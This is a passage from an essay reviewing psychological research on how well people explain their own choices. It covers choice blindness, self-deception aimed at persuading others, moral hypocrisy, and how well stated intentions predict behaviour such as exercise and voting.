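The stocking study can show that position influenced a group of shoppers, but not that any particular shopper's explanation was false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick that could show this for individuals. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then laid the photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked for the reasons. On three of these trials, he instead slid across a copy of the rejected face, which he had hidden behind the chosen one. The participant picked up the photograph of the woman they had rejected and was supposed to explain why they had preferred her.

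Participants noticed the swap at the time on only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including everything they reported in interviews afterwards, the figure was at most 26%. They caught more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the pairs looked less alike. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. They also described the trick to the participants who had missed every swap, without saying that they had just used it, and 84% of these participants thought they would have noticed.

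Some explanations mentioned features that only the swapped-in face had, so they can't have been memories of the original choice. If a man picks a blonde woman and then says he chose her because he likes dark hair, he got that reason from the photograph he was handed. Other participants described the face they had really chosen, such as by praising a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding wasn't smiling. Many answers, such as "she has a nice face", could have applied to either. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and swapped choices.

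*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented the method as the research programme that Nisbett and Wilson's article had lacked. The original paper also raises the more radical possibility that ordinary explanations may be invented too, since people explain choices they didn't make in the same way as choices they did. The similarity doesn't establish this, because an invented explanation can resemble a true one. It does show that a listener can't tell true explanations from false ones by how confident they sound.

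Other laboratories have reproduced the low rate of immediate detection, but many more participants report the swap later:

- In a computerised version with participants in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports that people caught 16.9% of swaps at once. But 75% of participants had mentioned a swap at least once by the time they had answered a general question about problems with the task.
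- In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants caught 18.9% of manipulations at once and 60.9% at some point.
- Adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* had immediate detection rates of about 10% and later ones of 55% to 58%. Children choosing between toys caught about half or more at once.

How often people notice a swap also depends on the materials. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people detected 34% of swaps with neutral faces and 18% with sad ones, so no single percentage measures how blind people are to their choices.

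### Noticing and saying nothing

The late reports suggest that some people notice the swap and keep quiet. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that the interviews had ruled this out. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested it more directly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). Participants chose between pictures on a computer, with eight swaps in 30 trials. An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. At the end, the researchers explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair.

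In the first experiment, 41 people judged colour photographs. They objected to 56% of the swaps as they happened. They later picked out about five in six of the swaps they had let pass, and rarely picked an unswapped pair. Before learning about the trick, 30 of the 41 mentioned that their selections had changed. Their pupils widened on swapped trials even when they said nothing.

Some people kept quiet because they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others because they assumed the mismatch was part of the experiment. Of the ten people who never objected, eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen. These eight knew they hadn't chosen it, so they weren't confabulating.

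This weakens the case for choice blindness considerably but doesn't eliminate it. In the second experiment, which used grey photographs of unfamiliar women like those Johansson and colleagues used, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, and they made more false accusations. Their pupils widened on those trials too, but pupils might respond to a mismatch that the person hasn't noticed. The computer and card methods also differ in ways that could matter. Far more people objected at once on the computer than in the card trick, and it is harder to accuse a man across the table of swapping cards than to blame a machine. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to the card version.

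People who miss a change may still know their own preference. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked on a ten-point scale, then showed them some of their ratings shifted by three points. Participants missed nearly 41% of the changes and explained those ratings as if they were their own. But when the researchers told them that some ratings had been false and asked again, they adopted the false rating on only 3% of trials, so they could still report something closer to their own opinion.

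Most of these choices were also trivial. Someone who barely prefers one stranger's face to another may have no reasons worth remembering, and may change their mind without much thought. Grassi and colleagues found that people objected more often when they had been confident in their choice, and cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands noticed about 85% of the swaps. However, the evidence that caring about a choice protects against the effect is mixed. A cash incentive made no detectable difference in Grassi and colleagues' own experiment, and neither did personal relevance among the adolescents.

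### A hundred choices between homes

Studies that use card tricks or identical stockings are designed to catch people out. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) instead tested how well people could explain ordinary choices between options that really differed. Participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. They then reported how much they had cared about each attribute and how they had combined them.

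The researchers checked these reports by working out the weights from people's choices. Suppose a person scores each home by multiplying its rating on each attribute by the weight she gives that attribute, then adding the results. Home A rates 0.5 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen, and home B rates 0.8 and 0.2. If she gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, A scores 0.555 and B scores 0.64, so she chooses B. With the weights reversed, she would choose A. One choice rules out few combinations of weights, but a hundred choices rule out many, and a computer can search for the weights that best fit her choices.

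Some people use shortcuts instead. Some decide on a single attribute, some count every attribute they care about equally, and some note only which home is better on each attribute, ignoring by how much. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum, so a person who accurately reported a shortcut could seem not to know how they had chosen. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of the shortcuts and found that only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum.

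The researchers then had to rule out the possibility that choosers got their weights right by remembering their choices and drawing the same conclusions as anyone else could. They recruited a new group of observers, paired each with one of the original choosers, and showed them all of that person's choices. They paid the observers according to how accurately they described how the person had chosen, but paid the choosers nothing for accuracy. Five studies included 1,144 participants after exclusions, and the researchers also asked 147 decision scientists and others in the field to predict the results for homes.

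| | Average correlation between reported and inferred weights | Share who got the whole method right |
|---|---|---|
| Choosers, homes (study 1A) | 0.80 | 35% |
| Choosers, homes, new sets of options (1B) | 0.86 | 36% |
| Choosers, films (2) | 0.57 | 47% |
| Observers of the choosers in 1A (3A) | about 0.63 | below 35% |
| Observers of the choosers in 2 (3B) | about 0.32 | below 47% |
| Experts' prediction for homes | 0.44 | 36% |

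Guessing at random would get the whole method right about 17% of the time. The experts predicted that figure well but badly underestimated the weights. Only three predicted a correlation of 0.80, and none predicted a higher one. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, predicting 0.32 on average.

About half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which made their choices easy to report. Without them, the averages for the three studies of choosers fall to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52, which is still high. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of the difference. People who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than anyone else.

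The observers' results are evidence for both sides. A stranger who has seen someone's choices can describe that person's priorities fairly well, at least for homes. Much of what choosers reported could therefore have come from inference. But the choosers were more accurate than the observers, even without being paid for accuracy. They may have drawn on private knowledge, such as memories of moving house, rather than on awareness of the choice as it happened. Morris and colleagues doubt this, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate, and observers who resembled their chooser in age, race and other characteristics did no better. They accept that neither result rules it out.

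The task also made introspection easy. A table named every attribute, and participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The instructions also told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, which people don't usually get told before ordering takeaway.

### Where the information runs out

Morris and colleagues' results are compatible with the position effect. The researchers put the two homes in random order on every trial, so any tendency to favour one side would have appeared as noise in their analysis, and they never asked about it. A participant could have reported her nine weights almost perfectly and still have favoured the home on the right whenever the two were almost equally appealing.

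High accuracy by itself also doesn't contradict Nisbett and Wilson, who expected people to be right about noticeable and plausible causes, and size and kitchen quality fit that description. But their theory doesn't predict the choosers' advantage over observers. If people infer their reasons from general knowledge about why anyone chooses a home, a paid observer with the full record should do as well. The new studies therefore weaken Nisbett and Wilson's explanation of why people are sometimes right more than they weaken the examples of people being wrong.

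The evidence suggests that people know a good deal about the considerations they weighed, especially when someone has named those considerations and they have had time to think. They know much less about influences they never treated as considerations, such as the order in which they looked at things. Nobody has properly tested the boundary between these two kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues suggest using subtle visual cues to change which attributes people rely on, then asking whether people can report the change. If they could, general knowledge would be a poor explanation of their accuracy, since few people have a theory about how visual cues affect their preferences.

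So step 2 is true of some parts of a choice and false, or at least exaggerated, for others. If the man who orders takeaways says he cares more about speed than price, he is reporting a weight, and he is probably a decent judge of it. His report is also close to a statement of what he wants, so Morris and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to stated desires than the swapped photographs are. If he says he chose the curry house because it is the best in the area, he may not have noticed that the app lists it first. Newell and Shanks mention diners who don't realise that an item's place on the menu affected what they ordered. To find out whether the list order affects him, somebody would have to change it and see what he buys.

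## Is self-explanation built to persuade?

Step 3 of the press secretary argument implies that people's mistakes about themselves should mostly flatter them, whereas a neutral interpreter should err in both directions. But people might also flatter themselves because it feels good. To test step 3, researchers have to vary how much someone could gain by persuading others, keep everything else the same, and see whether the person's beliefs change.

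### Deceiving yourself to deceive others

The biologist Robert Trivers supplied the theory behind most of these experiments. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) argues that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others without showing the signs of conscious lying. A man who believes his own exaggeration has no nervousness to hide and avoids the mental effort of lying. If listeners discover the exaggeration, they may also forgive an honest mistake more readily than a lie.

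Kurzban's objection that there is no single self to deceive doesn't apply to every kind of self-deception. If a restaurant owner stops reading reviews after the first good one, he ends up with too high an opinion of his food without hiding the truth from himself. Most of the experiments test only whether beliefs change when people have something to gain, which Kurzban would expect too.

### Fifteen euros for being believed

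In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) gave 288 people an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. They then told half the participants that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", in short face-to-face meetings, that they had done well. Before the meetings, everyone privately estimated their chance of having come in the top two of their group.

The researchers paid for these estimates through an incentive-compatible task, in which people do best by answering truthfully. Each participant named the chance of winning €3 that she would find as attractive as a bet paying €3 if she had come in the top two. The computer then drew a chance at random, and she received whichever bet her answer implied she preferred. Suppose she thinks her chance of having come in the top two is 50% but says 60%. If the computer draws 55%, she has to bet on her test result,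 although she would prefer the computer's bet.

Half of all participants must come in the top two, so accurate estimates would average about 50%. People who knew nothing about the meetings averaged 57.8%, and those who expected to persuade an employer averaged 62.0%. This difference was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant without one person in the comparison group who had put their chance at 5%. But a second experiment with 400 people found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%. Across the two experiments combined, the difference was about six percentage points.

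The payments don't prove that these beliefs were sincere. If the computer is equally likely to draw any chance, exaggerating by four points loses a contestant about a quarter of a cent on average, so she could knowingly exaggerate at almost no cost. The researchers did look for evidence that contestants wanted to appear consistent to the experimenter, and found none.

People who had no reason to expect a meeting were overconfident too. They may have had other motives, or they may have learned to think well of themselves because they usually have someone to impress. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

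Confidence helped people persuade. Before the meetings, the computer gave each contestant a hint about their result that was right three times in four, so some people gained confidence they hadn't earned. Each contestant then spoke one sentence to the employer, stating their chance of being in the top two. For every extra percentage point of private confidence that the hint produced, employers raised their own estimate by about a third of a point. Roughly half of this effect came from the number the contestant stated, and the rest presumably from face and voice.

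If von Hippel and Trivers are right, sincere confidence should matter most when listeners are good at spotting lies. Schwardmann and van der Weele tried to test this by giving some employers hints on how to detect lies, but a fault in randomising the hints made the results hard to interpret.

Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to persuade others. When participants could look for information about how they had done, they searched in ways likely to bring good news. They persuaded others in writing, so their faces and voices couldn't reveal a lie. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that self-deception exists to hide nervousness, though a tendency that evolved for conversation might still operate in writing.

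### Debaters who believe their side

At international debating competitions, organisers assign each team to a side at random and give it 15 minutes to prepare. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) used this random assignment to test whether arguing for a position changes what experienced speakers believe. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions, before and after the debates, and paid them for accurate answers.

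In one debate, half the speakers had to argue that the European Union's introduction of free movement was regrettable. In the survey, speakers estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Across the motions, after speakers had prepared but before they spoke, the two sides' estimates of such facts differed by about seven percentage points, with each side's estimates favouring its own arguments. Their estimates of which side would win the same debate in other rooms also differed, by six points.

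Hearing the other side for an hour didn't reliably bring debaters' views closer together, although online debaters could name more arguments against their own position afterwards. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either. More experienced debaters were about half as biased about facts, but just as biased about which side would win.

Debaters also divided up to €10 of the researchers' money between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched a side of the motion. Before the debate, the two sides' donations differed by only a tenth of a step on a nine-step scale, which could easily have been chance. Afterwards, the gap was a fifth of a step and statistically significant. Donations were the study's closest measure of what people wanted, and they moved least. Some online debaters may have rushed this question because it came last and was the most complicated.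 At the two in-person competitions, the gap before the debate was more than a quarter of a step.

Schwardmann and colleagues compared these results with earlier laboratory experiments, expressing each effect in standard deviations. An effect of one standard deviation would move an average person above about 84% of the comparison group.

| What people argued for | Participants | Change in beliefs or choices |
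|---|---|---|
| A wage in a fictitious dispute | 40 | 0.78 |
| One side of a fictitious trial (two studies) | 160 and 94 | 0.83 to 1.09 |
| An investment that earned the adviser a commission (two studies) | 99 and 900 | 1.15 and 1.52 |
| Their own test result, in person | 688 | 0.31 |
| Their own test result, in writing | 600 | 0.11 |
| A randomly assigned side in a debate | 473 | 0.26 for facts, 0.23 for confidence, 0.05 for donations |

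The laboratory effects are smallest for people's beliefs about themselves, the main subject of the press secretary view. The studies differ in too many other ways to draw a firm conclusion from this, and the larger estimates may be inflated. Schwardmann and colleagues knew of only one experiment in their comparison that anyone had repeated exactly, the trial study with 94 participants. The repeat found effects about half the original size.

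That trial study also suggests how the bias arises. People disagreed more about a fair settlement if they learned which side they were on before reading the case than if they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side seems to have changed how they read the evidence. The debaters prepared more arguments for their own side, and this partly explained the change in their beliefs. A debater who spends 15 minutes looking for reasons to regret free movement will have more of them in mind than reasons to welcome it. If she doesn't allow for this when she estimates the facts, she will favour her own side even if nothing in her mind has the function of persuading people.

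A press secretary could still work by one-sided search. Judges gave higher scores to debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side, so believing one's own case may be useful, whatever produces the belief.

### A coin that usually lands the right way

The psychologist Daniel Batson studied people who want to look fair. In experiments reported in *In a Very Different Voice* (1997), he and his colleagues had female students divide two tasks, one with a reward and one that was dull, between themselves and another participant. When nobody mentioned morality, 16 of 20 gave themselves the better task. In another study, 20 students could flip a coin in private. Ten did, and nine of those ten ended up with the better task. A fair coin would give at least nine out of ten people the better task only about 1% of the time.

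In this line of research, people who flipped the coin and took the better task rated their decision as more moral than did people who took it without flipping. Some of the flippers might have won the toss honestly, but Batson, Thompson and Chen found no support for this explanation of the higher ratings in *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*.

A student might have fooled herself by deciding what heads meant only after the coin had landed, so *Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So* (1999) used a coin with clearly labelled sides. The results still weren't fair. They became fair when participants sat in front of a mirror, with exactly half of those who flipped taking the better task. The researchers concluded that people avoid comparing what they do with what they think is right, and that seeing themselves makes the comparison harder to avoid. But when nothing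 had drawn attention to fairness beforehand, self-awareness led people to adjust their standards to fit their behaviour.

These students wanted to appear moral, as step 3 would predict, but they don't fit step 2 very well, because someone who sees a labelled coin land against her and takes the better task anyway has the relevant information. In three studies with 256 participants, *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* found that people would let a supposedly fair coin decide their payoffs only if they could fudge the result, which suggests they knew in advance that they might cheat. Batson and Collins (2011) argue that people need to deceive themselves at the moment of acting to break their own standards and still feel good about themselves. If so, anyone who cheats knowingly gets only part of the benefit.

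Some related findings have failed to replicate. In 2007 Valdesolo and DeSteno reported that people forgave unfair behaviour more readily in members of their own group. Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, repeated the experiment with 610 participants (the original had 76, according to APS). They did not reproduce the result, though they found other signs of group bias. That experiment was about judging other people, so the failed replication provides little evidence about the coin findings. Research on moral reminders is closer to the mirror study. Mazar and colleagues had found that such reminders reduced cheating, but the reduction disappeared in a set of 25 replications. Batson's early studies used groups of about 20, so larger replications would be valuable, especially of the mirror effect.

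### The bogus pipeline

Outside experiments with coins, researchers rarely know what information a speaker had. In 1971 the psychologists Edward Jones and Harold Sigall introduced the bogus pipeline, a method that can sometimes reveal it. The researcher connects a participant to an impressive machine and tells him, falsely, that it can detect his true attitude. If he believes this, he has little reason to lie, because he expects the machine to detect the lie.

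Suppose the man who orders takeaways writes on a questionnaire that he loves cooking, but admits it bores him when he is connected to a fake lie detector. The simplest explanation is that he knew this and hid it. If he says he loves cooking both times, either he does, or he doesn't and the part of him that talks is unaware of it. The bogus pipeline can therefore expose a lie, but it can't distinguish an accurate report from a confabulation.

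In 1993 Neal Roese and David Jamieson published a meta-analysis of 31 reports on the method. On average, people gave less socially desirable answers when they thought the machine could catch them lying. So some flattering self-reports are ordinary lies, which can be explained without the press secretary view. The finding doesn't show how much people still distort their self-reports when they are being sincere. A changed answer may also be a guess rather than an admission, because someone who hears that a machine can find his hidden dislikes might start to suspect that he has some.

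### Inventing reasons without an audience

People might also invent explanations to make sense of themselves. Yong, Li and Kanazawa argue in *Not So Much Rational but Rationalizing* that people rationalise largely to maintain the impression that they are coherent and rational. They trace the idea to Ernest Jones, who wrote in 1908 that people feel a need to give a connected and logical account of themselves. The split-brain patient's story about the chicken shed fits this idea.

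Most people think fairly well of themselves, so an explanation that fits their self-image will usually flatter them too. People with a low opinion of themselves provide a better test. A man who considers himself lazy might order a takeaway without realising that an advert on the bus had put the idea in his head. He should blame his laziness if he wants coherence, but on the press secretary view he should find a more respectable reason, at least in front of someone he wants to impress and who won't reward him for modesty. Coherence alone also doesn't explain why the chance to earn €15 made people more confident about a test they had already finished. Yong and colleagues accept that coherence isn't the only motive, and that people sometimes choose an explanation because they prefer it to the truth.

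The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory holds that people often learn their own attitudes as an outsider would, by observing what they do and in what circumstances. Bem thought this happened when a person's internal evidence was weak or ambiguous. He used the theory to reinterpret an experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, in which people did a boring task and then told someone else that it was enjoyable. According to Schwardmann and colleagues' summary, those who were paid $1 to say this later rated the task 1.8 points higher, on a scale from −5 to 5, than people who were paid nothing. Those who were paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. An observer would assume that somebody who praised the task for $1 meant it, whereas $20 is enough to explain the praise. Bem argued that the speakers drew the same conclusions about themselves.

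To distinguish self-perception from a press secretary, researchers should keep people's behaviour the same and vary only what they could gain from an audience. Schwardmann and van der Weele did almost exactly this. Both groups had taken the same test and neither had tried to persuade anybody, yet their estimates differed. The debaters are also a problem for Bem. They knew that the organisers had chosen their side at random, which explains their arguments as completely as $20 explains the praise. Bem's theory therefore gives them no reason to infer their beliefs from their arguments, yet their beliefs changed.

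Fiery Cushman proposed in 2020 that the function of rationalisation is instead to help people learn from their own actions. As Yong and colleagues explain it, instincts, habits and social norms guide much of our behaviour without our knowing why. By working out what would have made an action sensible, a person can make some of that guidance available to conscious reasoning. For example, a woman habitually avoids a street because of frights she has forgotten. Asked why, she decides that she must think it is dangerous and want to be safe. She had no such thought while walking, so her explanation is partly fiction, but it helps her plan her son's route to school. Cushman calls such rationalisations "useful fictions".

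If he is right, people should use their explanations in later decisions, including private ones, and should explain any action they could learn from, whether or not the explanation is flattering. On the press secretary view, people should put the most effort into explaining actions that listeners might object to, and shouldn't need the explanation once the listeners have gone. A researcher could test these predictions by asking people to explain a habit, either in private or to someone whose opinion matters to them, and seeing which explanations affect what they do next.

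The answer would also affect how much anyone should rely on stated wants. Suppose the man decides that he orders in because he is short of time, when he really does it from habit. If he then starts cooking with ready-chopped vegetables, his explanation would have helped someone predict that change, even though it was wrong about why he had been ordering in.

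## How well stated intentions predict action

Step 4 of the press secretary argument is that what people say they want is poor evidence of what motivates them. If that is right, knowing what people say they like or plan to do should do little to help predict their behaviour. Researchers have been testing this since the 1930s, and for decades the results seemed to show that self-reports predicted behaviour poorly.

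### LaPiere's tour

In 1931, the Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with two Chinese students (Fetter-Vorm, 2017, *Attitudes vs. Actions*). Because prejudice against Asian people was common, he expected many hotels and restaurants to turn the couple away, but only one of 251 did. Six months later, he wrote to ask the businesses whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

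The study is weaker evidence against self-report than it sounds. Whoever answered the letter may not have been the person who served the couple, and about half the establishments never replied. The letter asked about Chinese people in general, while the clerk at the desk saw two particular students travelling with a white professor. Turning them away in person would also have been more awkward than writing "no" in reply to a letter. Only one establishment refused the couple, so there was too little variation in behaviour to test whether the answers helped to predict who would serve them.

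LaPiere drew a narrower conclusion than people usually attribute to him. As Dockery and Bedeian argued in *Attitudes versus actions* (1989), he took an attitude to be a tendency to act in a certain way, and he was warning that questionnaires could fail to measure it. On this reading, the hoteliers acted on their real attitudes, and the letter was a poor way to measure them. That puts LaPiere close to step 5, but it doesn't support the idea that attitudes don't guide action.

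### Matching the question to the act

Wicker's pessimistic 1969 review made LaPiere's result look typical. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein blamed the poor predictions on the habit of testing general attitudes against single acts. They argued that the question should match the behaviour, a rule psychologists call the compatibility principle.

An attitude can predict a total over many acts much better than it predicts any one of them. Suppose people's fondness for home cooking correlates at only .20 with each of 20 acts, such as saving a recipe or making Sunday lunch, and the acts correlate at .10 with one another. If each act counts equally, the correlation with the total is *r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*), where *r* is the correlation with one act, *k* the number of acts and *c* the correlation between acts. Here that is about .53. Wicker would have counted 20 weak results, although the same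 attitude predicts fairly well who cooks a lot. Any single act depends on accidents such as an empty fridge or a late train, and these mostly cancel out over 20 acts.

To predict a single act, a question about intention has to be as specific as the act. Jekauc and colleagues criticise studies in which researchers ask people whether they intend to exercise regularly over the next six months and then count their minutes of exercise in one week. They suggest asking every day from Monday to Friday, "Do you intend to attend the fitness course this Friday?", and then recording who turns up.

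The principle could be used to excuse almost any failed prediction, since a defender of self-report can usually find some mismatch between the question and the act. Matching the question to the act also limits what the answer can show. A man's answer about cooking this Thursday may predict well whether he cooks that day, but it is weak evidence of how much he wants to cook in general, and his answer to that general question is the one dismissed in step 4.

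### What the reviews found

Later reviews found stronger relationships than Wicker had. Kraus (1995), in *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior*, pooled 88 studies of attitudes and later behaviour. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, summarise Sheeran's 2002 synthesis of ten meta-analyses of intentions. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, looked only at exercise, with 47,548 participants.

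| Review | What people reported | Studies | Average correlation with behaviour | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraus | Attitudes | 88 | .38 | 14% |
| Sheeran's 2002 synthesis | Intentions | 422 | .53 | 28% |
| Yang and colleagues | Intentions to exercise | 92 | .41 | 17% |

The last column is the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in people's behaviour that goes along with variation in what they said. Other reviews of intentions report similar figures, and *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* gives a range of 18% to 23% across many behaviours.

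Results vary considerably around these averages. Kraus found that attitudes predicted behaviour better when they were certain, stable, easy to recall and based on direct experience. In 2006 Glasman and Albarracín found the same for stability and ease of recall. So a survey about a food that respondents have never tasted should predict their shopping less well than a survey about bread.

Sheeran and Webb also report that, in correlational studies, stated intentions predicted behaviour better than personality or attitudes did, including implicit attitudes, which researchers try to measure without asking people directly. This fits poorly with the press secretary view, because if the part of the mind that talks had poor information about action, measures that bypass it should predict behaviour better.

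People sometimes report their own behaviour as well as their intentions, which can inflate the correlation between the two. For example, someone who likes to sound active can exaggerate both how much they plan to exercise and how much they do.

### Two readings of the same hundred people

Sheeran measured the gap between intention and action by dividing participants into four groups according to whether they intended to act and whether they did. Across studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening, a median of 47% of the people who intended to act did not (reported in Prestwich et al., 2015). Most of the mismatch came from these people rather than from those who acted without intending to.

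Studies of physical activity have found almost the same failure rate. In *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* (2013), Rhodes and de Bruijn found that 46% of people who intended to be active did not follow through. A larger synthesis ten years later, covering 25 samples and 29,600 people, put the figure at 47.6%.

A failure rate near a half sounds as if a researcher could replace the question with a coin. To see why that is wrong, take 100 invented people whose figures resemble the real ones:

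| | Acted | Did not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| Did not intend to | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The correlation between intending and acting is (32 × 36 − 28 × 4) / √(60 × 40 × 36 × 64), or about .44.

A pessimist can point out that 28 of the 60 people who intended to act did not, and that intentions explain only a fifth of the variance in behaviour. He can add that predicting everyone will do as they said gives 68 correct predictions, only four more than the 64 you would get by ignoring their answers and predicting that nobody will act.

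An optimist can point out that 53% of the people who intended to act did so, compared with 10% of the others, so those who intended to act were more than five times as likely to do it. Of the 36 people who acted, 32 had said they would. The correlation also could not have reached 1, because 60 people intended to act and only 36 did. Even if all 36 had intended to, it would have been .61.

Both are right, but their figures suit different purposes. The pessimist's are better for predicting how many people will turn up, since a gym that hires instructors for 60 people will have too many instructors. The optimist's matter more for deciding whom to invite. Step 4 is about evidence, and an answer that separates people with a 53% chance of acting from people with a 10% chance is fairly good evidence. The real figures for physical activity are similar. In the larger synthesis, about 52% of intenders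 did what they had planned, while about 14% of non-intenders did more than they had planned.

Sorting people into successes and failures also exaggerates the gap between intention and action. Somebody who planned 150 minutes of exercise a week and managed 140 can count as a failure, just like somebody who did none.

### Changing an intention to see what happens

Intentions and behaviour may be correlated because something else causes both. For example, a woman who runs every morning from habit will also say that she intends to run tomorrow. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Webb and Sheeran therefore collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 75% of the comparison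 group. Behaviour rose by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 64%.

This result is close to what we would expect from the correlations, though people often cite it as disappointing because behaviour changed less than intentions did. Sheeran's average implies that people whose intentions are one standard deviation stronger score 0.53 standard deviations higher on behaviour, so raising intentions by 0.66 should raise behaviour by about 0.35 (0.66 × 0.53). The match is rough, since the two reviews didn't cover the same behaviours, and it may not extend to exercise. In Rhodes and Dickau's 2012 review of experiments on physical activity, behaviour changed by only 0.15.

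A supporter of the press secretary view can accept all of this. A frightening talk about heart disease might affect both the systems that decide and the system that speaks, changing behaviour and stated intention without either causing the other. *Conscious Thoughts and the Causation of Behavior* (Baumeister, Masicampo and Vohs, 2015) describes a similar view held by Thomas Huxley, who in 1874 compared conscious thought to the steam whistle on a locomotive, which runs off the engine but doesn't move the train.

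Stated intentions could be good evidence of what people will do even if they have no effect on it, just as passengers can learn that a train is about to leave from a whistle that doesn't make it move. Whether stated intentions affect behaviour matters more for step 1, which separates the systems that speak from the systems that decide.

### Voters who said no

Election studies avoid the problem of self-reported behaviour, because public records list who voted. Rogers and Aida, whose surveys showed errors in both directions, give these turnout figures for people who made a definite prediction:

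| Election | Turnout among those who said they would vote | Turnout among those who said they would not |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential | 86.7% | 54.7% |
| 2009 New Jersey | 45.8% | 29.3% |
| 2011 Wisconsin recall | 82.7% | 39.5% |

The New Jersey survey covered only Black and Hispanic people who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006, so its sample was largely made up of occasional voters.

Social desirability bias can explain why some people say they will vote and then don't, but not easily why others say they won't and then do, since that answer makes nobody look good. Rogers and Aida considered whether this second group had only wanted to end the phone call. If so, turnout among everyone who said they wouldn't vote should have been unusually high compared with people who called their chances 50-50, and it wasn't. They may have failed to foresee the excitement of election day, but in 2008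 predictions didn't become more accurate over the five months before the vote. Some may have been expressing disgust with politics, but the surveys couldn't test this.

Past behaviour predicted turnout better than any of these answers. Of the people who had voted in both of the previous two general elections but said they would not vote in 2008, 75.7% voted. Of those who had voted in neither but said they were almost certain to vote, 64.8% did. Ranking the two groups by stated intention instead of voting record would therefore have put them in the wrong order.

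But people's stated intentions still helped predict turnout beyond their voting records. Among people with no recent votes, turnout was 64.8% for those who were almost certain they would vote and 31.5% for those who said they would not. Among regular voters, it was 93.5% and 75.7%. Only 54 and 70 people in these groups said they would not vote, but larger groups in New Jersey and Wisconsin showed the same pattern. In models that also included age and gender, self-prediction explained 4.0% of the variation in turnout in 2008, past voting explained 10.8%, and the two together explained 12.3%. In Wisconsin, the figures were 13.6%, 18.1% and 22.1%.

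People could have improved their forecasts by considering whether they had voted in the past. In Wisconsin, about 80% correctly remembered whether they had voted in an election that April. The researchers asked a random half of the sample to recall this before making their prediction, but 80.4% of them predicted correctly, almost the same as the 80.3% of the others. They seem to have had their past behaviour in mind but given it too little weight, as Dunning found when students forecast how helpful they would be.

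Others may have known their answer was doubtful. In *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote*, Rogers reports two studies in which campaign callers rated people who had just said they would vote. In the first, with 4,463 people, those rated certain to vote were twice as likely to do so as those rated unlikely. The second study traced the callers' success to signs of uncertainty and deception in how people spoke. If everyone had believed their own answer, the callers should have found fewer of these signs.

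The way pollsters word the question also causes some of the error in people's stated plans to vote. Barker, Block and colleagues (2024) combined the question about turnout with the one about which candidate people preferred, so that voting would sound less like a civic duty. Black respondents, who overstate their plans to vote more often than White respondents do, overstated them significantly less when asked this way.

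### Why intentions fail

People may fail to do what they said they intended because the report was false or because of something that happened afterwards. Researchers have looked for the conditions under which people do what they said they would, and most of these have little to do with honesty or self-knowledge.

Whether an intention lasts is the best single guide to whether someone will act on it. According to Sheeran and Webb, stable intentions predict behaviour better than intentions that people merely feel certain about, and in one study they still made a difference six years later. This is partly because people change their minds. If a woman intends in January to join a gym but drops the idea by March, a researcher who checks in April will count her as a failure, although her answer in January was true.

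Control over the act also matters. People carry out more of their intentions when the behaviour is easy, and socioeconomic status also affects how often they succeed. The evidence on whether people need to *feel* in control is mixed. Sheeran and Webb found no consistent effect across behaviours, while *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?* (Rhodes, Cox and Sayar, 2022) includes it among the factors that matter for exercise. Feeling in control may be a poor guide to having control. For example, someone may feel sure he can cook a stew tonight, then get home at nine, too late to make it.

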